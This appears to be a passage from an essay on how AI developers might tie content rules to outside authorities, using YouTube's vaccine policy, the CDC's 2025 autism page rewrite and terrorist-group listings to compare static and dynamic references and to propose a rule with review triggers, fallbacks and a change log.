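YouTube's rules on medical misinformation show what can happen when a company ties a rule to an outside authority and that authority changes. A rule on atrocity denial could face the same problem, because it also depends on an outside body to report facts accurately.

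In September 2021 YouTube extended its rules on COVID-19 vaccines to other vaccines. Axios' *YouTube cracks down on anti-vax misinformation* (2021) reported that YouTube would also close several prominent channels, including that of Children's Health Defense, a group affiliated with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. An early version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned content that posed a serious risk of harm by contradicting guidance from local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). YouTube warned that its policy could change when the guidance did, perhaps after a delay.

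YouTube dropped this policy's separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube revises misinformation policy and considers reinstating banned creators*. Its parent company later confirmed that some creators banned under those rules could apply to return. The rules on other vaccines remain. By July 2026 YouTube no longer named the WHO, leaving local health authorities as the only outside source.

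In the United States, the main such authority is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) told parents that no links had been found between any vaccine ingredients and autism. Kennedy became health secretary, with authority over the CDC, in February 2025. On November 19, 2025, the agency rewrote the page to call the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that research had not excluded a link. The new version also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. A footnote attributed this to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had backed Kennedy's nomination.

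Scientific and medical bodies objected. The next day the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, Susan Kressly, accused the agency of promoting "false information suggesting vaccines cause autism" (quoted in Patient Care Online, 2025). A week later, a group of autism and disability organisations cited dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people (AUCD, *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page*, 2025). In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), one researcher predicted more unreliable statements from "the junta that took over" the agency.

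The CDC's new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and DTaP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. That gap in the research isn't evidence that DTaP causes autism, and researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine far more closely. Because no set of studies can rule out every possible effect, doctors following the CDC's new standard could hardly state that any medicine doesn't cause a particular condition.

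The agency edited the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) notes that the claim about evidence was still on the page. In August, as the administration prepared to carry out an order from President Trump on childhood vaccines, Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

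This leaves YouTube's policy inconsistent. A video repeating the CDC's new sentence doesn't contradict the American health authority, so the general rule seems to allow it. Yet YouTube's examples of banned content still include "Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism". The CDC has not gone that far, but a creator who hints at the claim can now quote the agency in support. Whether a moderator removes the video might depend on whether they rely on the general rule or the example. The same video would contradict official advice in Britain.

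Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many American paediatricians have stopped sending families to the CDC for vaccine information, and that some now write their own. They had to find a replacement source after the agency changed, whereas a developer who uses an outside institution's definition can name a replacement in advance.

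### Fix the date or follow the changes?

Legislators have long had to choose between static and dynamic references. American federal agencies often write private technical standards into their rules, which is called incorporation by reference. Federal regulations limit this to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and exclude later revisions. To adopt a new edition, an agency must amend its rule, usually after inviting public comment. People can therefore find out exactly what the law requires, and a private standards body can't change federal law by revising its standard.

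A static reference becomes outdated as its source changes. For decades, the federal workplace safety rule on overhead cranes relied on a 1967 edition of an industry code, while the industry kept updating the code.

*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008) argues that dynamic references between countries save lawmakers work, can lead to better rules, and help countries that would all benefit from having the same rule. But a country that makes one also gives foreign lawmakers power over its own law. Dorf argues that this becomes more serious as the reference becomes harder to revoke. At the extreme, it amounts to giving up sovereignty, and a democracy loses some of its self-government.

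The Lacey Act, an American law against trading in illegally obtained wildlife and plants, covers goods obtained in breach of foreign law, so its scope can change when foreign law does. A timber importer in Oregon can face American penalties under a forestry rule that a foreign ministry adopted last month. In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Larkin (2015) examines whether the Act fits the US Constitution's rules on who makes federal law.

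A developer can leave an arrangement more easily than a country can, since no treaty binds it and it doesn't need a parliament's approval. It may still hesitate, because if it has told users for two years that its model follows the CDC, dropping the agency will look political, whatever the reason.

Neither a dynamic nor a static reference works in both of the cases above. With a dynamic reference, the model would have stopped treating HTS as banned once governments removed it from their lists, but it would have become less accurate about vaccines. A static reference would have kept the vaccine answer accurate but left HTS on the list indefinitely.

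Developers should follow changes to a legal status promptly, but check changes to a factual finding before accepting them. The British government and Parliament decide which groups are banned in Britain, so their decision makes the statement "HTS is banned in Britain" true or false. The CDC can only report the evidence on whether vaccines cause autism, and it can report it badly. Atrocity denial also mostly concerns questions of fact. If a future American president withdrew recognition of the Armenian genocide, the model should update its list of countries that recognise it, but its account of the deportations should stay the same.

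### How quickly can a model change?

A developer can update a system message or a classifier's written policy within a day, but a definition learned in training stays until the developer retrains the model. People who have downloaded a model may never get either update. Someone running a 2024 model on a laptop will still have the old definition unless they correct it themselves.

A quick change at run time may also work only partly. When Casanova and colleagues tested extra instructions, most of the models' initial errors remained. If a model learned from thousands of documents that HTS is a terrorist group, one line in the system message may not stop it from refusing to help with the charity worker's letter. The developer should give the model the same set of requests before and after each change and compare the answers.

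Adopting a changed definition quickly also has risks. A model that looked up the CDC's page for each question and treated it as binding would have changed its answers on November 19, a day before the American Academy of Pediatrics replied.

A developer could reasonably train the model on the parts of a rule that rarely change, such as what counts as recruiting for a group. The developer could then supply the names and dates at run time, after a person has approved them.

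### A rule that expects change

The table gives two versions of a rule that combines a static reference with a planned review.

| Part | Extremist groups | Vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Do not write recruitment, fundraising or propaganda material for a group on at least two of the three lists below. | Do not present a claim about vaccines and autism as established if it contradicts the source below. |
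| Source and date | The UN list for ISIS and al-Qaida, the US list of foreign terrorist organisations and the UK list of proscribed organisations, as of January 1, 2025 | The CDC's page on autism and vaccines, as of December 30, 2024 |
| Review trigger | A list adds or removes a group, or a court rules on a listing. | The CDC edits the page or changes its leadership, or a national medical body objects. |
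| Fallback | If a government stops applying its published test, ignore its list and require the other two to agree. | If the CDC changes its position without new evidence, use the American Academy of Pediatrics and the health agencies of two other countries. |
| Override | No list prevents the model from reporting facts, criticising a government or helping with ordinary dealings with one. | The model may always report what an authority currently advises, and who disagrees. |
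| Change log | Within seven days of a decision, publish what changed, who decided, why, and a sample answer before and after. | The same |

On January 1, 2025, HTS was on all three lists, so the model would refuse to write a recruitment post for it. The American removal in July would trigger a review, but HTS would stay on the developer's list because Britain and the UN still listed it. Britain's removal in October would leave only the UN listing. The reviewers would check that Britain had followed its own legal procedure, take HTS off the developer's list, and publish the decision. The UN's vote in November concerned two individuals, so it wouldn't affect the count. The model could have written the charity worker's letter at any time that year, because the override covers ordinary dealings with a government.

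The choice of American list matters because if the developer had named the second US list, HTS would still have had two listings after October, and the rule could have covered it until August 2026. A developer should choose the list before it knows which groups the choice will affect.

Some people will dislike that the model could write a speech praising HTS's 2024 offensive after October, even though the group's members were the same people as before. The developer could keep HTS on an in-house list, but it would then need its own reasons for treating the group as extremist. The developer's hate speech rule would still apply if the speech attacked Syria's Alawite minority.

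For vaccines, the CDC's edit of November 19, 2025 would trigger a review without changing the model's answers that day. The reviewers would look for new evidence and find that the DTaP reviews the agency cited dated from 2021 or earlier. They would also have the Academy's objection by the next day. They would turn to the fallback, and the model would keep telling parents that studies have found no link. If a parent asked what is now on the CDC's page, the model would describe the new wording and explain why medical bodies reject it. The July 2026 edit would trigger another review, probably with the same result.

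The rule would also have to allow for Kennedy being right. If his researchers published strong evidence of a link and other countries' agencies accepted it, the reviewers would have to change the model's answer. A rule to ignore the CDC under Kennedy would not allow for that change.

When the developer accepts one government's change and rejects another's, its own staff are partly in charge, because they have to decide what counts as new evidence. But the developer wrote down the test before either change happened, and outsiders can use the change log to check whether the reviewers followed it. The fallback could also go wrong because professional bodies have interests of their own, so the rule requires consulting agencies in other countries too.

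Neither case tests for concept creep, because labellers can become stricter without any change to a list or web page. For a hate speech rule, the developer could store 200 texts with their original verdicts and ask new labellers to judge them each year without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the labellers called 40 of the texts hateful in the first year and 70 in the third, under the same written definition, they would be applying it more broadly. The developer would then have to correct the labellers, or rewrite the definition and record the change in the log.
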